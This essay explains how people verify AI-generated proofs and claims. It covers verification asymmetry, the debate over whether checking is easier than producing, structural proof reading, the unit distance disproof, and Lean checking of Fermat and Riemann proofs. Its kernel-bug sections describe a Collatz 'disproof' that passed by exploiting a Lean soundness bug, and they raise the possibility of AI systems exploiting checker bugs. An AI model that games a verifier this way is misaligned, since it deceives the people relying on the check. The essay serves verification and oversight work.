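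According to the PCP ("probabilistically checkable proof") theorem, you can in theory rewrite any formal proof in a longer form that lets a checker reach the right verdict 99% of the time by reading only a fixed number of randomly chosen letters, however long the proof is. The rewriting spreads every flaw across almost the whole text. A straight line gives a rough idea of how this works. If you replace a pair of numbers *a* and *b* with the values of *a* + *bx* at 1,000 different points, changing either number alters at least 999 of the values, because two different lines cross at most once. Ordinary proofs, programs and reports don't spread errors this way, so a wrong step on page 90 can leave the other 165 pages looking perfect. To apply the theorem, someone would first have to write every step in a formal language, and a computer could then check them all.

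### Claims with no cheap check

Claims that something does not exist are usually much harder to check than claims that it does. A month before the matrix of order 668 appeared, *Multiplier obstructions for Legendre pairs of length 333* (2026) studied pairs of sequences with special properties that could be used to construct one. It narrowed the possible symmetries of such pairs to 30 and showed that 21 of them cannot occur, leaving nine undecided. This took new theory and an exhaustive enumeration of cases. A few hundred thousand signs are enough to prove that the matrix exists, but ruling out a symmetry requires dealing with every sequence that has it. The August matrix uses a different construction, so it doesn't settle whether these pairs exist.

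For the same reason, one successful attack proves that a program has a security hole, but there is no comparably short way to prove that it has none. The wedding couple's ring of quarrels is a lucky exception. The committee member's claim is also partly a claim that something does not exist, because the official wording requires a proof that there is no lasting smooth solution.

Claims about long-term effects can take much longer to test than to make. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to evaluate. An AI system could support the diet with a flawless analysis of people's weight after a month, but that would not show its long-term effects.

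In matters of judgment, the checker may be unable to say what a correct answer would look like. Wentworth's example is a buyer choosing the best fridge for their long-term values. Even if an AI system supplied a formal proof that one fridge was best, the buyer could not tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about those values. *Rubric Curriculum RL* describes the usual substitute, which is to have an approximate judge pick the best of several attempts. This raises the expected quality of the result but doesn't guarantee that it is correct.

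Preparation can make some of this checking easier. Wei notes that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and that good test cases do much the same for a program. Before reading the recommendation, a fridge buyer can write down that the fridge must fit a 60-centimetre gap and hold a week's shopping for four. The buyer can then check those requirements with a tape measure and the manufacturer's figures, but can't check whether they will still like the fridge in ten years.

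*Ascertaining Learning* (2026) argues that the tasks where AI is most useful, including research-level argument, are exactly those without such a bounded check, so checking them takes as much competence as doing them. The Jacobian and Hadamard results are counterexamples to the most general form of this claim. Both were research problems, but each was solved by producing one object with properties that a computer can test, and much research can't be settled that way.

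### Is checking easier than producing?

AI safety researchers disagree about how far the favourable examples generalise. Plans to delegate difficult research to AI systems depend on the answer, because people would have to judge the results. In 2022 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field. For instance, people can recognise a good paper they could not have written and test a computer chip they could not have built.

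Critics reply that checking seems easier than doing the work because people have chosen problems whose solutions are easy to check. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints "hello" and ends, but no method can decide for every possible program whether it will stop. Likewise, anyone can multiply two large primes and say that the product has exactly two prime factors, but a person who sees only the product may be unable to confirm it.

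Christiano answers that the checker can send back anything too hard to check. The person who multiplied the primes can hand them over as a certificate, and the programmer can write a program that obviously stops. This works well when the producer can offer an easy-to-check version. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) helps explain when that is possible. If a question has only one correct answer, anyone who can produce it can also check a proposed answer by comparing it with their own. If a question has many correct answers, a producer can pick an easy one, but a checker may receive a difficult borderline case. Even then, a clear rule can make checking easy. There are infinitely many odd numbers, for example, but the last digit is always enough to identify one.

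A different objection, from Wentworth, is that buyers often don't know what to look for. He expects that if he researched almost any object in his house, from the keyboard to the sink, he would find it worse than it could have been in ways he had never noticed. Defenders of Christiano's view say that it's still far easier to see whether a chair is comfortable than to build one. That is true, but a chair that feels fine in the shop can cause a sore neck after a month at a desk. The two sides are partly answering different questions, because checking can take much less work than producing and still miss something important.

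When reading is the only way to check work, checking may take at least as much effort as doing the work. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that reviewing another person's 200-line script takes more concentration than writing it, because the reviewer has to reconstruct the author's reasoning before judging it. Running the script on a case with a known answer, by contrast, might take a minute. Help in finding mistakes also reduces the effort. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike observes that deciding whether a reported bug is real is much easier than finding it. But confirming the reported bugs doesn't show that there are no others.

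Some experimental evidence on AI systems as checkers comes from *Hard2Verify* (2025), in which three models solved difficult mathematics problems and then judged the steps of their own solutions. Human annotators decided which steps were right. The models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right when solving, and *Hard2Verify* presents this as grounds for some optimism. The comparison is weak because a model that approved every step would agree with the annotators on exactly the steps it had got right, making its two scores equal. The result therefore shows only that the models did better than they would have by approving everything.

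Even if checking a piece of work takes much less time than producing it, checkers may not keep up as the volume grows. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era* (2026) points out that a better generator lets one person produce many more papers with little extra effort, while someone still has to check each paper separately. Suppose a referee needs one day to check a paper that would take a human author six months to write. If an AI system writes a hundred such papers a day, the referee falls ninety-nine papers further behind every day.

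## Following the argument without opening every part

When a claim has no quick test, the checker has to read the argument. But the committee member doesn't have to read all 166 pages with equal care. Seeing how the parts of the argument fit together takes much less time than following everything inside them, and it shows where to spend the remaining hours.

### Mapping the argument

Suppose an AI system tells a school that 240 pupils and ten teachers can visit a museum and be back for lunch at 12:45:

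1. Five coaches with 50 seats each will carry all 250 people.
2. The drive takes 40 minutes each way.
3. The museum's guided tour takes two hours.
4. If the coaches leave at 9:00, the group arrives at 9:40, finishes the tour at 11:40 and is back at 12:20.

The head teacher should start by drawing a diagram with an arrow to each step from everything it uses. Step 4 uses the other three, and it uses the driving time twice. The plan has 25 minutes to spare, so a drive that took 13 minutes longer each way would make everyone late for lunch. In a longer argument, the diagram would also show any circular reasoning, where two parts rely on each other. The checker can skip any part that has no path of arrows to the conclusion.

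Next, the head teacher checks that each part's assumptions hold where the argument uses that part. The museum's figure of two hours may be for a group of up to 125. The school would then need two tours, and if the museum can give only one at a time, the coaches would return at 14:20.

The head teacher also checks that the argument uses each conclusion as stated. If the coach company wrote only that it owns five coaches, step 1 goes beyond what the company wrote, because the school needs all five to be free that day.

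Last, the checker chooses which parts to examine in detail. The head teacher might ask the coach company how long the drive takes on a weekday morning, and leave the museum to plan its own tours.

These checks require only the statement of each part, as with the engineer's figure for the aquarium. A lemma might take three lines to state and ten pages to prove, so a checker can go through all the connections between the parts of a long proof without reading how most of the parts are proved.

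AI systems often make mistakes at these joins. Najib Idrissi, a mathematician who uses language models heavily in research, worries most about plausible passages where an extra assumption slips in or a theorem is applied in a setting where it doesn't hold. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) warns that a model can surround one such mistake with a lot of sensible mathematics.

An AI-made proof may also contain more citations to follow than a human one. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, had three models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* and recorded what each proof cited. The human proofs contain 1,889 citations. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about 3,575 over three runs, and the two newer models used more than 4,900 each. About 40% of the AI citations were to definitions, postulates and other foundations, compared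 with 13% of the human ones.

Many of the extra arrows are harmless because they state what is implicit in the human text, and a link to a definition is quick to check. Checking gets harder when a model rebuilds a known result from the foundations, because a new argument then replaces a theorem that people have relied on for centuries. If the textbook theorem is exactly the result required in the proof, the checker can use that theorem instead and skip the new argument.

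### Choosing which parts to open

New ideas, such as a lemma that an AI system produced last week, deserve the most attention because nobody has relied on them yet. If a textbook theorem were false, some of the many people who have used it would probably have noticed.

Mistakes also go unnoticed where two fields meet. Suppose an architect measures a building's floor area to the outside of the walls, but a heating engineer's formula uses the area inside them. Both specialists are right by the conventions of their own fields, so neither would find the error by rechecking their own work. Someone has to compare what the architect provides with what the engineer needs.

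Words such as "clearly", "obviously" and "by a standard argument" mark steps that the author left out. A checker can try to write the missing lines, and should examine the step in detail if that fails. The length of a step is a poor guide to its difficulty, at least in AI-generated text. Idrissi complains that language models spend several paragraphs on elementary details and hide the key point in a turn of phrase.

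Finally, the checker should look at the parts that much else depends on. The number of arrows leaving a part is a rough guide, but a lemma used only once can still be essential. The checker can also ask what would remain of the conclusion if the part were false. The school could replace a missing coach with one from another company, but a drive of an hour and a half would ruin the whole morning.

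### An argument with 40 links

Suppose an argument has 40 links, all of which must hold. A careful reader has approved every link, but each still has a 1% chance of containing a fault the reader missed. If these faults are independent, the probability that the whole argument is sound is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, so the reader should be much less sure of the conclusion than of any single link.

Now a second reader checks all 40 links and catches 90% of the remaining faults, which the author then repairs. The chance of a fault in each link falls to 0.1%, and the probability that the whole argument is sound rises to 0.999⁴⁰, or about 96%. This requires the second reader to be independent of the first. If the two tend to overlook the same things, and the second catches only half of what the first missed, the probability that the argument is sound is 82%.

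The risk is rarely spread so evenly. Suppose four of the links contain new ideas and each have a 9.1% chance of a fault, while the other 36 are routine and each have a 0.1% chance. The average is still 1%, and after one reading the argument has a 66% chance of being sound. If a second reader checks only the four new links, that chance rises to 93%. If the second reader instead checks only the 36 routine links, it rises to just 68%, even though that is nine times as many links to check.

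### Proofs written in levels

An author can show the structure of an argument in the text itself. In 1983 the mathematics educator Uri Leron criticised the usual way of presenting a proof, as a single line of steps from the assumptions to the conclusion, because readers often meet a construction long before they learn what it is for. Leron proposed writing proofs in levels instead. The top level gives the main argument and takes some results for granted, and the lower levels prove those results.

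About a decade later the computer scientist Leslie Lamport proposed a stricter version, which was meant to make it harder to prove things that are false. Each step has a number and names the earlier steps it uses. Its own proof is either a short paragraph or another list of numbered steps. Here is a small proof in this style that the square of an odd number *n* is always 1 more than a multiple of 8:

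```
1.  n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k, because n is odd.
2.  n² = 4k(k + 1) + 1, by step 1.
    2.1  (2k + 1)² = 4k² + 4k + 1
    2.2  4k² + 4k = 4k(k + 1)
3.  k(k + 1) is even.
    3.1  One of any two consecutive whole numbers is even.
    3.2  An even number times a whole number is even.
4.  n² is 1 more than a multiple of 8, by steps 2 and 3.
```

A reader can stop at the four main steps and see that the last one follows, because four times an even number is a multiple of 8. Anyone who doubts step 3 can open it without reading the algebra under step 2. However, the layout can't guarantee that the lowest steps are true, and a false step looks as tidy as a true one.

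A checker can ask an AI system to rewrite its proof in levels. The new version may contain a different argument, so the checker should treat it as the work to be checked. For example, ChatGPT turned a wrong proof about a polynomial into a correct one when it translated the proof into Lean. Some systems already map the argument while they search for a proof. Liu describes one called Danus, in which a team of AI agents shares a graph of the facts it has verified and how they depend on each other.

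In one experiment, showing readers the structure of a proof did not help them. Roy, Inglis and Alcock (2017), in *Multimedia resources designed to support learning from written proofs*, tested "e-Proofs", which use audio commentary and animations to draw attention to the logical relationships in a proof. Some undergraduates studied an e-Proof and others an ordinary written one. Both groups did about equally well on a test straight afterwards, but the e-Proof group remembered less at a later test.

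The result is weak evidence about levels, because an e-Proof adds commentary to a proof without rearranging it. The students were also trying to learn the proof, whereas a checker is looking for mistakes. But people may remember less when someone else points out the connections. If so, a checker has a reason to draw their own map before comparing it with one from the AI system.

### How mathematicians read proofs

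Interviews suggest that mathematicians read proofs by structure. In *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, Weber and Mejía-Ramos (2011) identify three strategies: relying on the authority of others who have read the proof, going through it line by line, and reading it in modules to work out how its main chunks fit together. All three involve some reasoning that is not strictly deductive, such as trusting a step because it worked in an example.

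People can be wrong about their own habits, so other researchers have recorded where readers look. Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, tracked the eye movements of research mathematicians and beginning undergraduates while they judged whether purported proofs were valid. The undergraduates spent a larger share of their time on surface features, while the mathematicians moved back and forth more between consecutive lines. Inglis and Alcock take this back-and-forth movement as a sign that the mathematicians were working harder to supply warrants, the unstated reasons why one line follows from another.

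Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, recorded experts' eye movements as they read entire research papers and the individual proofs within them. They found no evidence of skimming, although many mathematicians report that they skim a proof before reading it closely. Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, asked people to read either to judge a proof or to understand it, and found negligible differences in how they read. A checker who wants a map of the argument before the details should therefore draw one on paper, because reading as usual may not provide it.

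These studies describe what readers attend to, and attending to the right things doesn't guarantee the right verdict. The mathematicians in the 2012 experiment sometimes disagreed about whether even short proofs were valid. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians to judge the same argument from undergraduate calculus, and the respondents disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it.

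In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) gave 94 mathematicians five arguments. The mathematicians largely agreed about the typical proofs but disagreed about two unusual arguments, one visual and one computer-assisted. Many disputes may therefore be about how much detail a proof needs rather than whether a particular step is false. If one expert accepts an argument and another rejects it, the checker should ask the one who rejected it which step fails and why. The checker can often judge that answer even if they couldn't have found the problem alone.

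### The unit distance proof

Nine mathematicians provided a research example of these methods in May 2026, when they published their own version of an AI proof they had checked. The proof concerns a question Paul Erdős posed in 1946: given *n* points in the plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart?

Nine points in a line give eight pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives twelve. A large grid gives about 2*n*, because most points have four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair includes two points. Erdős improved on this by shrinking the grid. If the spacing is one fifth, a point far from the edge has 12 neighbours at distance 1, because 5² + 0² and 3² + 4² both equal 25. That makes about 6*n* pairs. Other spacings give even more pairs, but the total grows only slightly faster than *n*.

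Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better than his grids. An OpenAI model found arrangements with at least *n* to the power 1 + δ pairs, where δ is a fixed number greater than 0, for infinitely many values of *n*. When *n* is large enough, this is more pairs than his grids can produce.

According to OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, the model's answer first went to an AI grading system, which reported high confidence that it was correct. OpenAI's own researchers examined it next. After some AI-assisted checking and rewriting, the company sent a draft to outside mathematicians. The researchers asked one of them, Daniel Litt, because he was familiar with infinite class field towers, the most specialised tool in the proof, and he was soon convinced.

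#### The map

The proof has a geometric part and an arithmetic part. The geometric part uses moves of length 1. Each point in the shrunken grid has 12 such moves to other grid points. If most of the *n* points have many moves that stay within the set, the set has many unit distances.

The arithmetic part has to supply the moves. These come from number fields, systems made by adding numbers such as *i* or √5 to the ordinary fractions. The degree of a number field is how many fractions you need to write down one of its numbers, so the field of numbers *a* + *bi* has degree 2. Erdős's grid uses only that field, while the new proof uses fields of higher and higher degree.

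The moves come from a counting argument. The proof picks *t* prime numbers that "split completely", meaning that each breaks up into as many factors as the field allows. In a field of degree 2*f*, each prime has 2*f* factors, which form *f* pairs. Choosing one factor from every pair gives 2ᵗᶠ different products. These products fall into classes, and any class containing many of them yields equally many moves. If there are at most *H*ᶠ classes, some class contains at least (2ᵗ/*H*)ᶠ products. So if 2ᵗ is greater than *H*, the number of moves grows exponentially with the degree. The number of points grows at most exponentially too, so the number of moves per point is at least a fixed power of *n*.

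One theorem connects the two parts and lists everything the geometry needs from the arithmetic. The degrees must grow without limit, the same *t* primes must split completely in every field, and 2ᵗ must be greater than *H*. *H* must also be the same for all the fields, because if it grew with the degree, it might overtake 2ᵗ and the argument would fail. A remark in OpenAI's paper confirms that the proof fixes these constants before it lets the degree grow. A checker can compare this list with what the arithmetic part proves without knowing how the fields are constructed.

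#### What the nine opened and what they left closed

Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, call two lemmas the key novelty of the argument and prove both in full. One is the step from moves to points in the plane, and the other is the counting argument. They do not reprove that suitable fields exist, but cite results from the 1960s, mainly a theorem by Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich that number theorists use widely.

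They did check that the theorem applies. It concerns groups, which can be described by generators (basic operations that combine to give all the others) and relations (equations that the operations obey). The theorem implies that a group of the type in the proof is infinite if it has *d* generators and at most *d*²/4 relations. The group here describes the symmetries of a tower of number fields, and if it is infinite, the tower contains fields of arbitrarily high degree.

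Alon and colleagues give an example built from the primes 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17. Its group has five generators and at most six relations. Six is just under 5²/4, which is 6.25, so the theorem applies. Without the 17, there would be four generators and possibly five relations. Five is more than 4²/4, which is 4, so the theorem might not apply.

The example also requires the prime 101 to split completely at the bottom of the tower. This comes down to whether −1, 5, 13, 17, 21 and 33 each differ from a square number by a multiple of 101. They do:

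- 10² = 101 − 1
- 45² = 20 × 101 + 5
- 35² = 12 × 101 + 13
- 44² = 19 × 101 + 17
- 18² = 3 × 101 + 21
- 29² = 8 × 101 + 33

Someone who has never seen a proof of the Golod–Shafarevich theorem can check these sums and confirm that 6 is less than 6.25. They still have to trust the textbook results behind the theorem and the numbers of generators and relations.

#### What they simplified

The model had used many primes. Each extra prime doubles 2ᵗ but also adds relations to the group, and the theorem no longer applies if there are too many relations, so the model had to balance the two effects. After reading the proof, Will Sawin, one of the nine, noticed that high powers of a single prime would work instead. The powers can be as high as necessary without adding relations, so no balancing is needed. The nine also built their towers from a type of field that simplifies the notation.

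Simplifying the proof was also a way of checking it. The nine wrote out a complete argument of their own, so the result no longer depended on every detail of the model's version. But the two versions share their main ideas, so they are not as independent as two separate discoveries would be.

The simplified proof gives an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is enough to refute the conjecture because any fixed exponent above 1 does so. Sawin (2026) soon raised the exponent to 1.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*.

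Anthropic's model Mythos produced a weaker result with fewer black boxes. As *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026) explains, the proof needs only fields made from *i* and square roots of primes, and does not use the Golod–Shafarevich theorem. Its arrangements still beat the precise bound that Erdős conjectured, *n* to the power 1 + *C*/log log *n*, although their exponent falls towards 1 as *n* grows. A reader who is uneasy about the towers can therefore check a disproof of that bound without them.

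#### Nine readers, but not nine full checks

The nine mathematicians did not all check the same things, so nine names on a paper do not mean that nine people independently read every part. Timothy Gowers writes that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory for a detailed assessment, and instead comments on what the proof implies about AI. Thomas Bloom later explained the construction for readers who know as little algebraic number theory as he had known a month earlier. In *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields* (2026), he chooses not even to state the Golod–Shafarevich theorem, which is a sensible way to explain the proof.

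Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, objects that the model's paper failed to credit closely related ideas in earlier work. This matters for checking as well as fairness, because a reader who doesn't know that a step resembles a published one may spend days on it as if it were new.

Wood also points out that this success does not show how often AI systems have wrongly claimed to have a proof. The nine had a short, correct proof, well-known theorems for its hardest parts, and experts who knew those theorems. Victor Wang writes that checking went relatively smoothly because the complete proof fits on a few pages, and that people might have been less willing to check the details if it had been just a bit longer.

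## Having a computer check the small steps

The unit distance proof was short enough to read, but if a proof runs to millions of lines, only a computer can go through all of it. The computer needs every step written in a language without gaps or ambiguities. A proof assistant is software for writing and checking arguments in such a language. There are several, and Lean is the most popular among mathematicians, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.

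### A short proof in Lean

Here are a definition, a claim and a proof:

```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem sum_even (a b m n : Nat) (ha : a = 2 * m) (hb : b = 2 * n) :
    IsEven (a + b) :=
  ⟨m + n, by rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first line defines an even number as one that equals 2*k* for some whole number *k*. The next two lines state the claim: if *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n*, then *a* + *b* is even. The last line is the proof. It offers *m* + *n* as the *k* in the definition, so it has to show that *a* + *b* = 2(*m* + *n*). The command `rw` rewrites this equation in three steps:

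1. Replace *a* with 2*m*, which gives 2*m* + *b* = 2(*m* + *n*).
2. Replace *b* with 2*n*, which gives 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*).
3. Multiply out the bracket, using a rule from Lean's library, which gives 2*m* + 2*n* = 2*m* + 2*n*.

Both sides are now the same, so Lean accepts the proof. If the last line had given *m* + *n* + 1 instead, the two sides would have differed and Lean would have reported an error.

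The command `rw` is a tactic, a program that fills in detailed logical steps for the author. A tactic may have bugs, and an AI system may choose the wrong one. Neither mistake should get an invalid proof accepted, because the detailed steps all go to the kernel, a much smaller program that accepts or rejects each step according to fixed logical rules. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* explains that the kernel would still catch an invalid proof if the tactics or the library were faulty. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) point out that people and AI systems can search for a proof however they like, because a small trusted program checks the result.

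Having a computer check the small steps lets people check arguments they don't fully understand. Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist, still had small doubts about one of his own proofs. According to slides from Lean (2026), a team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof in Lean and simplified it without fully understanding it, and the proof needed only minor corrections.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

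Until recently, people had to translate proofs into formal language by hand. Formalizing Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. The Mathlib library saves some of this labour because new proofs can cite its theorems, which Lean has already checked and which now number nearly 300,000.

AI systems have made it much faster to translate proofs into code that a computer can check. Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contained an error, which he repaired with Richard Taylor. As Bailey (2026) recounts in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*, the version published in 1995 is 129 pages long, relies on many earlier results, and took months to verify. Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean code for the theorem in eleven days. The code follows a 1995 account of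 Wiles's argument, according to Xena Project's *FLT* (2026), and develops parts of the theory that the argument needs.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Experts had already accepted a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but they had not accepted one of the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture about the zeta function limits how far the count of prime numbers can differ from its expected value.

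On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Claude. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, describes the release as 175,187 files of Lean code with no comments. Alpöge also posted a four-page note sketching some of the ideas, but no paper. A prose draft had grown past 250,000 pages, and Alpöge acknowledged not having mastered large parts of the argument.

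The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. The volunteers had answered Buzzard's four questions about AI-generated Lean code. Any checker can use these questions as a procedure.

#### 1. Is the statement right?

Mathlib defines the Riemann hypothesis in two lines. In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. These exceptions are part of the classical hypothesis. Without the exception for negative even numbers, the statement would be false, because the function is zero at −2.

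People had to check that the formal statement matched what mathematicians have in mind, since no program can do that. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described the statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have worded it to suit Claude's argument. Their project also proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, and a badly wrong definition of the functions involved would probably have caused trouble in that proof. Experts in Lean and number theory had also examined the statement.

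Alpöge had not published a written proof, so the checkers did not have to compare the code with one. When Bastounis and colleagues made that comparison for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work, they found mismatches.

#### 2. Does the code compile?

Compiling means running all the files through Lean to check for errors, which can require a large computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the Fermat code, his own machine quickly ran out of memory. Buzzard writes on Xena that he told the company he could make no claims about the code until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled.

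Buzzard had put the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files. The Lean manual similarly warns that Lean code can perform arbitrary actions while it compiles, and that malicious code could compromise the computer so badly that no later check run on it could be trusted.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT had compiled all 175,187 files of the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis without an error by 16:43 UTC on the day of the announcement (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Dozens of others soon reported that the code compiled for them too.

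#### 3. Does the code prove that statement?

The final theorem in the code is named `riemannHypothesis`, but the name doesn't guarantee that the theorem states the Riemann hypothesis. An author could change the definition of the zeta function somewhere in the 17 million lines and then prove an easy statement about the new function.

To rule this out, people wrote a short "challenge" file that uses only Mathlib. It states the Riemann hypothesis and four related theorems, with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, in place of each proof. A program called Comparator checks whether the theorems in the submitted code are exactly those in the challenge file. Comparator and a second, independent tool both reported a match. Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

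A proof can match the right statement and still assume something it shouldn't. Lean allows authors to add axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof, so an author could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom. But Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. Sutherland's list for the five theorems contained only Lean's three standard axioms, one of which is the axiom of choice. A `sorry` left in any of the proofs would also have appeared on the list.

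#### 4. Do independent checkers accept the proof?

A computer can miss errors because its kernel is faulty or because the submitted code has tampered with the checking. The volunteers therefore exported the proof as a file of about 62 gigabytes, containing logical steps but no code to run, so that other programs could check it separately from the original code.

Sutherland's page gives the following results for 20 November, as of 22:05 UTC:

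| Checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | Accepted every compiled file; still working through the exported proof |
| nanoda, written in Rust | Accepted the exported proof in 28 minutes |
| con-leche, written in Lean | Accepted the exported proof in just over three minutes |
| lean4lean, written in Lean | Accepted every compiled file, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |

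People still had to interpret the results. An older version of con-leche stopped without a verdict because it did not support one kind of definition in the proof. A careless reader might have mistaken that for a rejection. A newer version supported that kind of definition and accepted the proof.

The communities' statement of 21 November lists the official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof, but Maier reports that this check was still unfinished the next morning. The discrepancy was small because the official kernel had already accepted every compiled file, though Buzzard and others were still waiting for the full Comparator run.

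A shorter proof soon made checking easier. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that Comparator matched the shorter proof's five statements with the challenge file, and that all six kernels accepted the proof. The run took five hours.

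### When the kernel itself has a bug

A serious kernel bug can let an author prove anything. If a kernel accepted a proof that 0 = 1, you could multiply both sides by 7 to get 0 = 7, and derive any other false statement in a few more steps.

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted. According to the conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise multiply it by 3 and add 1. Kumar's code exploited a bug in Lean's kernel and did not find a counterexample. Leonardo de Moura (2026), who created Lean, explains the bug in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. For certain complicated definitions, the kernel builds a simpler auxiliary version. Any part of the original that was never used dropped out of the auxiliary version, and the kernel never checked it,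 so an author could hide an invalid expression there.

Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of receiving a report with a short example. But nanoda had accepted the false proof too. It checked the place that Lean's kernel skipped, but the expression hidden there happened to trigger a different bug in nanoda. Its developers had fixed that bug a week earlier, but Kumar had used an old version. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

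In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), a developer of the proof assistant Isabelle, argues that Lean's kernel contains too much. Paulson also knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel missed, but two days later de Moura reported several. An OpenAI researcher had used an AI system specialised in security to find further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. Independent checkers therefore do help, but anyone who relies on them needs current versions. Paulson's criticism of the kernel's design still stands, and Lean's developers are now working on simpler kernels.

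Bugs outside the kernel can also mislead people. In September, *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) showed a few lines of nonsense that Lean displayed as a checked proof. The bug was in how Lean cuts pieces out of text. It affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann hypothesis proof. A successful compilation alone would therefore have been weaker evidence than it looked, and the independent checks of the exported file mattered more.

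### Checkers with a proof of their own

Testing can find bugs in a kernel but cannot show that none remain. The programmer Joachim Breitner wanted a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that the work began in July, with Claude writing the code. The first design had to justify every step of every proof again in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. This made it too slow, so Breitner abandoned it.

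The checker con-leche avoids that overhead because a single proof covers everything it accepts. As de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, the proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts can be interpreted consistently in set theory. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

The proof covers con-leche's checking method but not the compiler that turns its Lean code into machine instructions, and that compiler may have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. Lean and Rust use different compilers, so the same compiler bug is very unlikely to affect both.

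Claude found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It also wrote con-leche and con-leche's correctness proof, under Breitner's close supervision. Lean's official kernel has checked that correctness proof, so nobody has to take Claude's word that con-leche is correct, even though Claude may seem to have checked its own work. The kernel's check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, just as you can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051 whoever gives you the factors. People still have to read the theorem about con-leche and decide whether it guarantees what they need.

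Con-leche still depends partly on the official kernel, because a bug in the kernel could have let through a false proof that con-leche is correct. Even then, the volunteers would have been misled in November only if con-leche had a mistake that made it accept a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis and nanoda accepted the same false proof. Nanoda is a separate program by Chris Bailey that does not rely on con-leche's correctness proof.

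So far, Breitner has not seen an AI system exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. If a system did try, extra checkers would help only if the trick failed on at least one of them.

### What still depends on trust

The statement needs the most attention, even when the kernels work perfectly. The website Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied Buzzard's questions to 26 of the site's own Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26, but thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved. The site also found that two files no longer compiled in the newest version of Lean, so a checker should record which version produced a result.

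Learning to read Lean statements may take less time than many mathematicians expect. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Mitchell Taylor (2026) estimates that about ten hours of classes taught him enough to check later that AI systems had formalised his papers correctly. He already knew what the theorems in those papers should say. A committee member without that knowledge would need a specialist's help, even if they read Lean well.

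Using Lean also requires some trust in its logic. Lean uses type theory, in which every expression has a type, such as "whole number" or "proof of this claim", while most mathematicians learned set theory. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves that Lean can establish exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers as standard set theory with infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals" added. These are infinite sizes so large that the standard axioms cannot prove they exist. The Riemann hypothesis can be written as such a statement, so anyone who accepts the stronger set theory has no separate reason to doubt Lean's logic when it is used to prove the hypothesis.

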